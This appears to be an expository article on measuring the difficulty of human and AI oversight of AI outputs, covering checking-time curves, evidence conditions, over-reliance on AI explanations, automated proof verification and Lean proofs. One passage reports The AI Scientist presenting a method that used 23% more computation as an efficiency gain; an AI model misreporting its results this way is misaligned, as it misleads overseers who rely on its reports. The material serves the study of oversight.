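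Better overseers can also be faster, so a longer checking time does not necessarily mean better checking. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger timed 416 airport screeners who looked for bombs in 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained one. The 82 screeners who had practised with a training program detected bombs much better than the others. They took 5.7 seconds on average to raise a correct alarm, compared with 9.1 seconds for the untrained group.

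The same person usually judges better with more time, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* describes seven studies of factory inspection that found similar effects of working speed whatever the product. People decide, knowingly or not, how much evidence to gather before they answer. Heitz (2014) points out in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* that average time and average accuracy therefore depend on both the difficulty of the task and the strategy of the person doing it. Two overseers may be equally able even if one takes two minutes and is right 70% of the time, while the other takes eight minutes and is right 90% of the time.

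Sorting ordinary checks by how long they took does not show how extra time affects accuracy. Overseers tend to spend longest on the answers that puzzle them, so the longest checks may be the least accurate even if extra time helps. Heitz simulated an experiment in which longer deadlines always raised accuracy. Among responses under the same deadline, accuracy could still rise, stay level or fall with response time, depending on whether wrong responses tended to be faster or slower than right ones. The experimenter therefore has to set the checking time to measure its effect.

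### Accuracy under several time budgets

*Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves* (Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein, 2015) uses time limits to measure the effort in small online jobs such as labelling a picture. Workers did each job under limits such as 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 16 seconds, and the researchers recorded how often they failed at each limit. In the paper's illustration, all 20 workers fail at one second, 18 fail at two seconds and none fail at eight. A smooth curve fitted to these points shows how the error rate falls as workers get more time. The researchers also read from the curve the time at which the error rate falls to 10%, which is four seconds in the illustration.

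Checking can require much less time than people choose to spend on it. Workers who had to find a spelling mistake in a sentence took 10.9 seconds on average without a time limit, but 5.5 seconds was enough to reduce the error rate to 10%.

To apply the method to checking, an experimenter who knows which answers are right gives overseers a mix of right and wrong ones, and requires a verdict on each when the time limit runs out. No overseer should judge the same answer twice, because what they learned the first time would help them the second, but different overseers can judge it under different limits. Heitz advises choosing limits that cover more than the range of times people take when unhurried, and varying the order of the limits so that the effect of practice is not mistaken for an effect of time. Three limits are enough for a rough curve, and many studies use five to eight.

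An announced time limit can change how an overseer works. Someone with two minutes may go straight to the conclusion, while someone with twenty may start by reading the sources. Interrupting overseers without warning and asking for an immediate verdict shows how far an ordinary check has got. Heitz describes a study of simple choices where announced deadlines and unpredictable signals gave similar curves. The results may differ more for long checks, which leave more room for planning. If overseers will know their time limit in practice, the experiment should announce it too.

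### How an area becomes a measure of effort

Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein reduce each curve to the area under it, the error-time area (ETA), which is a length of time because it multiplies an error rate by a duration. Suppose overseers need two minutes to judge half of the answers correctly and six minutes to judge the other half. The error rate is 100% for the first two minutes, 50% for the next four, and zero after that. The area is 2 × 100% + 4 × 50% = 4 minutes, which is the average time needed per answer. Unlike the average of recorded checking times, the area excludes time that overseers spend after they could have given the right verdict.

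In the 2015 study, the area ranged from 1.6 seconds for a yes-or-no question about a picture to 11.7 seconds for looking up a fact online. The ranking of tasks by area closely matched the workers' own ranking by effort. The area also put two picture-labelling tasks in the right order when ordinary timing did not. With no time limit, workers took slightly longer to type a label than to choose one of 16, at 6.9 seconds compared with 6.4. But they reached a 10% error rate sooner when typing, after 4.2 seconds compared with 5.0, and the area was slightly smaller for typing, at 3.1 seconds compared with 3.2.

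In most of these tasks, workers had to produce something. A verdict of "right" or "wrong" is easier to guess, so when half the answers are right, the curve starts at an error rate of about 50%. The experimenter can rescale the curve so that the error rate from guessing counts as 100%.

Errors that never disappear are a more serious problem. If overseers still misjudge some answers after unlimited time, the area under the error curve keeps growing as the experimenter extends the time axis. Rescaling the curve so that it ends at zero makes the area finite, but can make an answer that hardly anybody can judge seem very easy to check. For example, if the error rate falls from 50% to 45% within a minute and then stays there, the rescaled curve falls from 100% to zero within that minute, so its area is less than a minute. Experimenters therefore need to report the area together with the error rate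 that remains at the longest time budget.

### A model of the search for errors

A simple formula can replace a fitted curve if finding an error is like searching for a lost object. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows this formula from search theory, which the US Navy developed in the 1940s. If an answer contains an error, the chance that an overseer finds it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

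where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the mean time it takes to find an error that is there. The formula assumes that the overseer searches steadily without getting a better idea of where to look, so an error that has escaped notice so far is as likely to turn up in the next minute as it was in the first.

Lijo's examples use a κ of 5 minutes. The table compares this with answers where κ is 20 minutes.

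| | κ = 5 minutes | κ = 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found within 5 minutes | 63% | 22% |
| Errors found within 10 minutes | 86% | 39% |
| Errors found within 20 minutes | 98% | 63% |
| Time needed to find 90% | 11.5 minutes | 46 minutes |

A ten-minute limit would make supervision look fairly reliable for the first kind of answer and poor for the second, although an overseer with enough time could judge both. Going from finding 90% of errors to finding 99% takes another 11.5 minutes for the first kind and 46 minutes for the second.

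If an overseer accepts every answer in which they find no error, their false acceptance rate in this model is e^(−V/κ) after V minutes of checking. The area under this curve, which is the error-time area for wrong answers, equals κ. The experimenter can estimate κ from the share of planted errors that overseers catch under different time limits.

### Slow to check or impossible to judge?

The formula implies that an overseer with enough time would find every error. An overseer who doesn't know enough about the subject may read the crucial step ten times without seeing what is wrong with it. To allow for this, the formula needs a ceiling, A, which is the share of errors that the overseer could ever find:

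share of errors found = A · (1 − e^(−V/κ)).

The next table compares two kinds of answer. The first is slow to check, with a κ of 20 minutes, but the overseer can recognise all the errors (a ceiling of 100%). With the second, the overseer searches quickly but can recognise only 45% of the errors.

| Time budget | Slow to check (κ = 20, A = 100%) | Often beyond the overseer (κ = 5, A = 45%) |
|---|---|---|
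| 5 minutes | 22% found | 28% found |
| 10 minutes | 39% found | 39% found |
| 30 minutes | 78% found | 45% found |
| 60 minutes | 95% found | 45% found |

An experiment with a single ten-minute limit could not distinguish these cases. More time would help with answers that are slow to check, but for the others the overseer needs training or better evidence. At least one of the time limits should therefore be long enough for the curve to flatten.

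Ghylin and colleagues interpret their curves for airport screeners in a similar way. More effort helps on the rising part, where a screener may not yet have looked at the right spot. The level part reflects the information available to the screener, who may look straight at a bomb without recognising it. The curves fitted the data fairly well, but the screeners chose how long to look, so the misses that set the ceilings may include bombs they would have found by looking longer.

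Many answers also need some reading before a check can begin. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, a study of how people process sentences, uses a curve that includes such a delay:

d′(t) = λ · (1 − e^(−β(t − δ))) for times t after δ, and 0 before.

Here d′ is the measure of ability from signal detection theory, λ is its ceiling, β is how fast it rises and δ is the delay before it starts to rise. Measuring these quantities separately can change what an experimenter concludes about an overseer. Heitz describes an experiment in which people with high and low working memory had to identify a letter surrounded by distracting ones. On the confusing displays, both groups were at chance when they answered very fast and about equally accurate when they had enough time, but the low-memory group improved more slowly in between. If the experiment had used only one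 moderate deadline, that group would have seemed less able.

Lijo's model has no curve for false rejections, so they need a separate one. A longer check may clear up a misunderstanding, but it also gives an overseer more chances to find fault with a right answer. Suppose an overseer rejects 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones after two minutes, and 70% of wrong answers and 45% of right ones after twenty. The share of errors caught has more than doubled, but the difference between the two rejection rates is 25 percentage points at both times, so the extra 18 minutes have mostly made the overseer stricter.

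The screeners' results also show that training can affect the two curves differently. Trained screeners raised correct alarms faster than untrained screeners did, but both groups took about nine and a half seconds to raise a false alarm. A d′ curve combines both kinds of error in one measure, so it can't show which of them changed.

### Why trust shortens a check

How long an overseer searches depends on how likely they think an error is. Suppose a share q of drafts contains an error. An error that the overseer finds costs R minutes to repair, and one that they miss costs c minutes later on. After V minutes, the chance that a draft still contains an undiscovered error is q · e^(−V/κ). In the next minute, the overseer would find such an error with a chance of roughly 1/κ, which would save c − R minutes. The extra minute is therefore worth spending as long as

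q · e^(−V/κ) · (c − R)/κ > 1.

In this model, an overseer who stops at the right moment leaves an error in a share κ/(c − R) of drafts. With Lijo's example values of 5 minutes for κ, 10 for R and 600 for c, this is 0.85%. The share is the same for any q high enough to make checking worthwhile. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the overseer should spend about 12 minutes on each, and if 2% are wrong, about 4 minutes. The errors are equally hard to find in both cases, so the difference in checking time does not reflect a difference in supervision difficulty.

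If 10% of drafts are wrong but the overseer believes that only 1% are, they stop after less than a minute. This saves 11.5 minutes of checking, but they miss ten times as many errors. The additional errors lead to an average loss of 45 minutes per draft, so the net loss is 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten leads to a loss of only about 7 minutes. The sizes of these losses depend on the search formula. The prediction that too much trust makes checking faster and worse holds for any formula, because a lower expected error rate never makes a longer check more worthwhile.

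Lijo finds the same pattern in a study of consultants working on a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those who used the model with some instruction took 26.2 minutes on average and were right 60.0% of the time, while those who worked without the model took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. It is unclear from the data whether the consultants trusted the model too much or saw little reason to check because they had so little at stake. Much of the time they saved may also have come from writing less rather than checking less.

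Checking can become faster and more accurate at the same time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people checking whether a court case meets the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling a court can make when the defendant does not respond. With the assistant, reviewers spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. A smaller κ in the search model can explain this result, since an overseer who finds errors sooner can stop earlier and still miss fewer of them.

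### AI reviewers that expected too few errors

Lijo tested the prediction about trust using an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer. It checked short business briefs, each containing nine figures on three companies, such as revenue and net income. Each brief was either correct or contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's financial statement at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check the whole brief. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Lijo measured effort by counting lookups, since an AI model's speed is a poor measure of how thoroughly it checks.

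When the number of lookups was fixed, the reviewer caught 0% of errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The search formula, with a κ of 3.1 lookups, fitted these results somewhat better than a straight line. It predicts about 62% for three lookups and 95% for nine. Lijo used only 25 flawed drafts for each number of lookups, so chance could explain the shortfall at three. The formula fails in principle at nine, because nothing is left to look up.

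When the reviewer could choose how much to check and knew the true share of flawed drafts, it nearly always checked either everything or nothing. When 2% of drafts were flawed, it looked up nothing in about three quarters of its reviews, and when 10% or more were flawed, it checked all nine figures every time. The model had predicted that checking would increase gradually. The amount of checking still depended on the expected error rate rather than on how hard the drafts were to check.

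In the main test, 30% of the drafts were flawed, but Lijo told some reviewers that the rate was 3%. Of the 40 reviews by these misinformed reviewers, 29 included no lookup. They accepted 9 of the 12 flawed drafts, a false acceptance rate of 75%, so a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of all the briefs. None got through when reviewers knew the true rate. Based on the time values in the instructions, the misinformed reviewers saved 21 minutes per draft but caused an average loss of 135 minutes.

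The reviewers missed these errors only because they looked up fewer lines. Whenever a reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Lijo warned another group to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this did not help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing, and errors got through in 17.5% of this group's briefs.

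The misinformed reviewers were following their instructions sensibly, because looking up all nine figures took 27 minutes, while an error rate of 3% implied an expected loss of only 18 minutes. The experiment shows that being told a false error rate can be enough to make a capable overseer check badly. It used one model and errors that were obvious once the reviewer looked in the right place, so it doesn't show how people would behave or how trust affects the checking of answers that are hard to judge.

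An experimenter who measures checking time has to control what overseers believe about the error rate. If overseers expect hard problems to have more wrong answers, they may spend longer checking the answers to those problems even when they are no harder to judge.

### Review time and claims about speed

Checking time also limits how much time people can save by using AI. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on work tasks from 44 occupations. For a subset of 220 tasks, professionals estimated that a task took them 404 minutes on average, and other professionals reviewed those estimates. Expert graders took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work, according to logs from the grading software.

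GPT-5, a model that newer ones have since replaced, was 90 times as fast as the professionals, which implies about 4.5 minutes per task. Graders preferred its work to a professional's 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what happens if a professional reviews the model's work and redoes the whole task when it isn't good enough:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

This is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. If the professional instead asks for new attempts until one is good enough, the expected time is (4.5 + 109)/0.39, or about 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as working without the model.

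Both calculations assume that failed work is worthless. Lijo calculates the opposite extreme, in which failed work takes no time to fix. The professional still spends 113.5 minutes waiting and reviewing, so the work goes at most 3.6 times as fast. A perfect model with the same speed would have the same limit, and one that answered instantly would raise it only to 3.7. Further gains have to come from faster review or from leaving some work unreviewed.

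The figure of 109 minutes is only a rough estimate of supervision time, because the graders ranked pieces of work against each other and explained their choices rather than deciding whether one piece was acceptable. The calculations also assume that a review of that length is perfectly accurate, although the figure doesn't measure accuracy. The completion time is uncertain too. A summary table in the same paper gives a mean of 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes, for the same 220 tasks. With that figure, review would take 19% of the completion time instead of 27%, and the limit would be about 5 instead of 3.6.

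### Recording the time

A few very long checks can pull the average far above the typical time. In GDPval's summary table, the median time to complete a task was 5 hours, the mean was 9.49 hours and the longest was 100 hours. The median describes a typical task better, but planners need the mean to estimate total time. Someone who allowed 5 hours for each of the 220 tasks would set aside 1,100 hours and need almost 2,100. Checking times may well be as uneven, so researchers should report both the median and the mean.

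Comparisons also depend on the type of average. Lijo reanalysed a study of experienced programmers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. After an adjustment for how long the programmers had expected each task to take, AI tools lengthened the work by 19% as measured by the geometric mean, which gives the same weight to every proportional change. The tools increased total hours by 24%.

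Dropping unfinished checks from the data can make AI answers seem easier to supervise than they are. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded mathematical proofs by AI models, judges could decline to grade a proof if they lacked the expertise or found it too convoluted. This is sensible for collecting reliable labels, but an estimate of supervision difficulty based only on the completed grades would leave out many of the hardest proofs.

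Suppose overseers finish six checks in 5 minutes each and abandon four after 30 minutes. The finished checks have a mean of 5 minutes, while the mean over all ten is at least 15. The median over all ten is still 5 minutes, however long the abandoned checks would have taken, because more than half were finished. The experimenter also has to decide how to count the abandoned checks. If an unchecked answer would be published in practice, giving up on a wrong one is a false acceptance. If a second overseer would judge the answer instead, their time belongs in the total.

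Researchers should record preparation time separately from the time spent on each answer. If an overseer needs 20 minutes to read the background and 5 minutes per answer, judging a single answer takes 25 minutes, but judging ten answers to the same question takes an average of 7 minutes each. GDPval's figure of 109 minutes comes from the first time each grader assessed a given task, so it includes this preparation. Patwardhan and colleagues expect repeated reviews of the same task to be quicker.

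The elapsed time of a check can be much longer or shorter than the labour it takes. If an overseer spends 5 minutes starting a test that runs for two hours, the check takes over two hours but only 5 minutes of work. Two people who check an answer side by side for 10 minutes use 20 minutes of labour. *TQTS-Bench* (2026), a set of questions for testing how well AI models write database queries, had two people work out each answer independently and a third resolve disagreements. Its software recorded active review time and actions such as running a query, so that the researchers could report human effort as well as elapsed time.

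For AI overseers, elapsed time also depends on the hardware and on how many copies run at once, so the number of lookups or the cost of the computation is often more informative. Lijo had a small model write briefs and a larger model review them, and compared this with the larger model writing the briefs alone. The reviewed briefs took 3.2 times as long but cost only 2.2 times as much.

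## How much evidence does an overseer need?

More time does not help an overseer who lacks the material to judge an answer. The right evidence can make a hard check trivial. For example, an overseer given the two prime factors of a 260-digit number only has to multiply them. The required evidence for an answer is the least material a specified overseer needs to reach a target accuracy within a time limit.

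The target has to limit false rejections as well as false acceptances, because an overseer with no evidence can avoid every false acceptance by rejecting everything. The time budget matters because a 400-page report may contain the sentence that settles a question but be of little use to an overseer who has two minutes. Required evidence also depends on who is judging, since an accountant may need only a balance sheet that other people could not interpret.

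To measure required evidence, an experimenter gives comparable groups of overseers the same answers with different material, and records each group's error rates and checking times. The material given to a group is its evidence condition. Each condition needs its own overseers because people can't choose to forget a source they have read. More material isn't always better. In Chen and colleagues' test with restaurant recommendations, a long account of the checking steps made AI overseers reject more of the correct recommendations.

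### From a bare answer to a formal proof

The evidence conditions below run roughly from the one that leaves the overseer the most to judge to the one that leaves the least.

| Besides the answer, the overseer gets | What is left to judge | How a wrong answer can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole question | The overseer makes the same mistake as the solver |
| A worked solution | Every step, and whether a step is missing | A convincing argument hides the mistake |
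| Sources | Whether they are reliable and support the answer | The solver leaves out sources that disagree |
| A named error | Whether the error is real and serious | The answer contains a different error that nobody named |
| A reference answer | Whether the two answers mean the same | The reference answer is wrong too |
| Tests | Whether the tests cover everything that matters | The answer fails only in untested cases |
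| A formal proof | Whether the formal statement matches the question | The proof is of a different statement |

The order can vary by task. Good sources may settle a historical question better than any argument, and tests that cover little may be less useful than a worked solution. A named error, such as a reported security flaw, helps the overseer reject an answer more than accept one, because the answer may contain other errors.

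The later conditions also take more work to prepare, because an expert has to produce the reference answer or write the tests before the overseer can use them. Required evidence describes only what the overseer needs, so the work of preparing it is a separate figure.

### Counting sources and steps

One could try to measure required evidence by counting the sources behind a claim or the reasoning steps that lead to it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures for auditing research reports written by AI agents, including such a count. It also proposes that each report come with a provenance graph, a machine-readable map that connects every claim to its sources through the reasoning in between.

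- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to sources.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source actually supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts in the evidence that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert takes to verify a claim, given the claim, its part of the graph and the cited sources.

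In the paper's example, an agent makes three claims about whether language models answer more accurately when they can look up documents, and cites four sources. A reader can trace one of the three claims, so coverage is 33%. One of the four citations supports its claim, so soundness is 25%. The agent's report discloses neither of the two conflicts, so transparency is zero.

A report can have high coverage but low soundness. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case in which The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them, was given the task of reducing the computation needed to train neural networks. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23% more computation, yet its paper presented the result as improved efficiency. Linking that claim to the experiment would have made the claim traceable, but the experiment contradicts it.

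Three of the measures depend on judgments that can be wrong. For soundness, a person or a model has to decide whether each source supports its claim, and that overseer can make errors too. For transparency, somebody has to find all the real conflicts before calculating the share disclosed. Audit effort measures only time, so an expert who accepts every claim at a glance makes a report look easy to audit. An experimenter could prevent this by planting errors in some claims and reporting the expert's error rates next to the minutes.

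Expert time is expensive, so Rasheed and colleagues suggest automatically counting the steps and sources on a claim's path through the graph instead. But this count can differ greatly from what an overseer needs. If three independent archives give the same date for a treaty, the count is three, though a reader may need only one of them. And a single step may contain a statistical inference that takes a day to check. An agent could also improve its score by leaving out steps, which would make the claim harder to verify.

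The count is a fair substitute when the overseer has to check every item, the items take about equally long to check, and the graph leaves nothing out. Lijo's business briefs nearly meet these conditions, because a full check meant looking up all nine figures. For other material, researchers would first have to validate the count. They could have experts check a sample of claims and test whether the count predicts both checking time and errors. Even then, the result would hold only for similar claims, since a step in a legal argument may take much longer to check than a step in a calculation.

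### Documents, passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three evidence conditions. They recruited 162 people in the United States through a crowdsourcing site and asked them to check facts that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The facts for each article were the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The team had a language model write the wrong answers, and a researcher edited them to match the style of the correct ones.

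One group of 54 could open the whole article. A second group got the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search. A third got an explanation written by a language model. Neither of these last two groups could see the article.

| Evidence | Seconds per correct verdict | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
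| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the two before them, on the assumption that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Accuracy and the acceptance rate both include the right answers that people accepted, so these cancel when one figure is subtracted from the other, which gives

FAR = (acceptance rate − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6.

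The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. But people with an AI explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the article, and were just as confident. This difference barely shows in the accuracy figures because most of the answers were right, and the explanation group accepted nearly all of those.

In signal detection theory, material that informs raises d′ because it makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart, while material that merely persuades lowers the criterion because it makes all answers look more acceptable. The error rates in the table give a d′ of about 2.0 for the article, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the explanations, with criteria of −0.3, −0.1 and −1.2. These values are rough because they come from group averages. They suggest that people with explanations could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well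 as the others but were much more inclined to accept answers.

No group judged the answers alone, so the experiment can't show how much any of the material helped. The explanations did contain some information, because the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong even though the researchers had asked it to justify each answer, and they left those explanations in. Participants learned only that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so they had some reason to treat a one-sided defence as an independent check. A model told to look for errors might have misled them less.

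The form of help mattered little for short answers such as a location. For lists and summaries, people judged more accurately with the whole article than with an explanation. People with the passages accepted fewer of these answers than people with the article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people with the passages may have rejected answers they could not confirm from three paragraphs.

The evidence an overseer needs depends on the error limits. People given the three passages stayed within limits of 30% for false acceptances and 20% for false rejections, and needed only about half a minute per answer. If false rejections may not exceed 10%, people need the whole article. The experiment had only 15 answers, so a group just inside a limit may exceed it on other answers.

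### Quotes help, verdicts persuade

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of help on a harder task. People judged whether a sentence from a reply by Google's chatbot Gemini was accurate, and could search the web. The reference label was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It checked each sentence many times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed with its own majority verdict.

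Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual participants 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among participants was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then asked what help people should get on the 280 doubtful sentences. They compared ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. The table shows three of the groups. It splits their accuracy by whether the AI's verdict was right, even for people who could not see that verdict.

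| Help | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% figure is calculated from the other two in its row. Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as doing worse with help than without it when the AI is wrong. By this definition, people over-relied on the fuller output, while those who saw only search results and quotes did not. The quotes seem to have informed people, since they raised accuracy when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. Some quotes may have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

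Over-reliance in this experiment includes more than false acceptance, because participants could also follow the AI in rejecting a true sentence. The published accuracy figures combine the two kinds of error. Training labels would suffer more if people in the third group mostly followed the AI in accepting false sentences than if they mostly followed it in rejecting true ones.

The best form of help also depends on how reliable the assistant is. Compared with quotes alone, the fuller output with reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, the fuller output would give higher accuracy once the AI was right more than about three quarters of the time. The AI was right much less often than that on the doubtful sentences. Accuracy could therefore have been higher with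 the fuller output in an experiment that included the easy sentences, even though quotes alone worked better on the sentences that people had to judge.

Showing people a debate made up of two AI outputs, one for the view that the sentence was accurate and one against, caused no over-reliance but did not help either, with accuracy at 64.9%. Specialists in the DeepFact project had gained a lot from comparing two opposing cases, but they were choosing between their own reasons and an agent's. In this experiment, lay people had to read twice as much text as with any other form of help, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

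Every form of help made people slower, and search results on their own slowed them the most. Irons and colleagues found the opposite, probably because the passages and explanations in their study replaced an article, while people in this experiment got the AI output in addition to whatever they looked up themselves.

The evidence people needed also changed as they gained practice. In a later round, unassisted participants judged 74.1% of the doubtful sentences correctly, slightly more than the earlier group that had quotes. Quotes no longer made a measurable difference, and the full output with reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%. In separate groups, paying people a bonus for accurate work did not reduce over-reliance.

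The study's best result, 91.3% overall accuracy, came from combining the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes by people who had seen the quotes. That was two points higher than with votes by unassisted people, but some of the gain may have come from practice, because the researchers had opened the round with quotes to everyone who had taken part before. They also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to report the results.

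### Judging one alleged error at a time

An overseer who reads a long proof has to search all of it for errors. If someone claims that line 12 divides by zero, the overseer only has to check whether it does and whether the proof depends on that line. Nie and colleagues based their error-finding system, OSVerify, on this difference.

The first part of OSVerify, the proposer, looks for possible errors. A language model splits the solution into two pieces and can split each of those again, which gives up to seven overlapping texts, including the whole solution. For each text, the model lists everything that might be wrong. It sees the full solution while doing this, so that it does not report an error just because the text lacks context. The second part, the validator, then judges separately whether each proposed error is imaginary, minor or substantial, meaning serious enough to invalidate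 the solution.

The validator judges each proposed error 16 times. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one error receives. OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold, so a single serious error is enough for rejection.

Under this rule, a single false alarm by the validator is enough to reject a correct solution. Suppose the proposer lists ten groundless errors in a correct solution, and the validator confirms each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that it confirms at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%. To keep that chance below 5%, the validator can confirm only about one groundless error in 200.

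Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with voting, in which the same model, gpt-oss-120b, judges the whole solution 16 times. They used problems from the Putnam competition, the proofs from Hard2Verify, and the 94 solutions to research-level problems in FirstProof-Eval. The table shows the share of wrong solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the right ones.

| Test set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
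|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With OSVerify, experts would have to review about 30 of every 100 wrong Putnam solutions, compared with 62 with voting. If 5% of all solutions were right, experts would read about 7 solutions for each right one kept, down from 13, according to the review-burden formula. Averaged over the three test sets, OSVerify reduces the number of wrong solutions left for experts by 46%, or by 57% after training the validator further.

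OSVerify uses more computation than 16 votes, but this does not explain its advantage. Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 did not improve voting on Putnam or FirstProof-Eval. When both methods could use about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution, OSVerify rejected 86.2% of the wrong solutions and voting rejected 41.4%.

The percentages in the table are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used to calculate the percentages. When they chose a threshold for Putnam on separate right solutions, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and 2 of the 50 right ones. Voting rejected none of the wrong ones. The limit on false rejections is also hard to test with so few right solutions. FirstProof-Eval contains only 35, so a 5% limit allows one false rejection.

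On FirstProof-Eval, the model's area under the ROC curve is 0.68 for separating right solutions from wrong ones, using labels from people, and 0.90 for separating substantial errors from minor or imaginary ones, using labels from an audit by GPT-6 Astra. This rise is the clearest sign that a named error makes judging easier, although the two figures describe different items. The 0.90 is also too high if the audit and the validator share some misconceptions.

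The figure of 0.90 also excludes errors that the proposer failed to find. If the proposer misses a solution's only mistake, the solution passes however good the validator is. This sets a ceiling on the share of wrong solutions that OSVerify can reject, similar to the ceiling set by errors that an overseer cannot recognise however long they look. On Hard2Verify the validator had already reached that ceiling, which explains why further training did not help there. The rise from 35.9% to 58.0% in the table better measures how much the whole method improves verdicts on FirstProof-Eval.

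Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify with stronger models to review 11 preprints in which OpenAI reported solutions to central problems in mathematics. OSVerify found significant mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after revision. OSVerify should therefore have rejected these papers if the reference label records whether the proof is correct as written, but not if it records whether the theorem is true.

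The review shows that a list of specific errors can direct experts to mistakes that OpenAI's models had missed. It doesn't estimate the false rejection rate, because all 11 papers contained mistakes. To know how much expert time the method saves, we would also need to know how many reported errors the experts had to dismiss as groundless.

### What a formal proof leaves to check

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

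To use Lean, someone writes the theorem as a formal statement and then writes the proof in code. A small program called the kernel checks each step against basic logical rules, and the check fails if a step does not follow. The kernel could contain a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written separate kernels in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

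Once a proof checker accepts a proof, nobody has to read the argument to know that the formal statement is true. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question, and differences are easy to miss. When Lean subtracts 5 from 3 as natural numbers, the result is 0, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what a mathematician expects. A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions, as with any claim about all numbers that are both even and odd.

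Checking a theorem's statement can take far less work than checking its proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that in 2026 Anthropic's Claude models wrote 13 million lines of Lean code to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and that the finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic, the only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. An overseer who wants to know whether the theorem is Fermat's has to understand that line and the definitions it uses. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, compiled the code himself and ran checks on it. If difficulty were measured by the number of reasoning steps, this would be among the hardest proofs ever to verify.

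For newer questions, the statement can be the difficult part. Later in October, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The problem was to show that the theory's equations rest on sound mathematics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five external physicists compared the Lean code with the problem and confirmed that it matched. They did not need to master the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand".

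The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that OpenAI's theorem is weaker than the one the prize problem requires. The official problem description excludes "weak existence" as a solution unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory, and the post argues that OpenAI's theorem establishes only weak existence. The post does not dispute the Lean check. To settle the objection, an overseer needs to know exactly what the prize problem requires, which the Lean kernel cannot determine.

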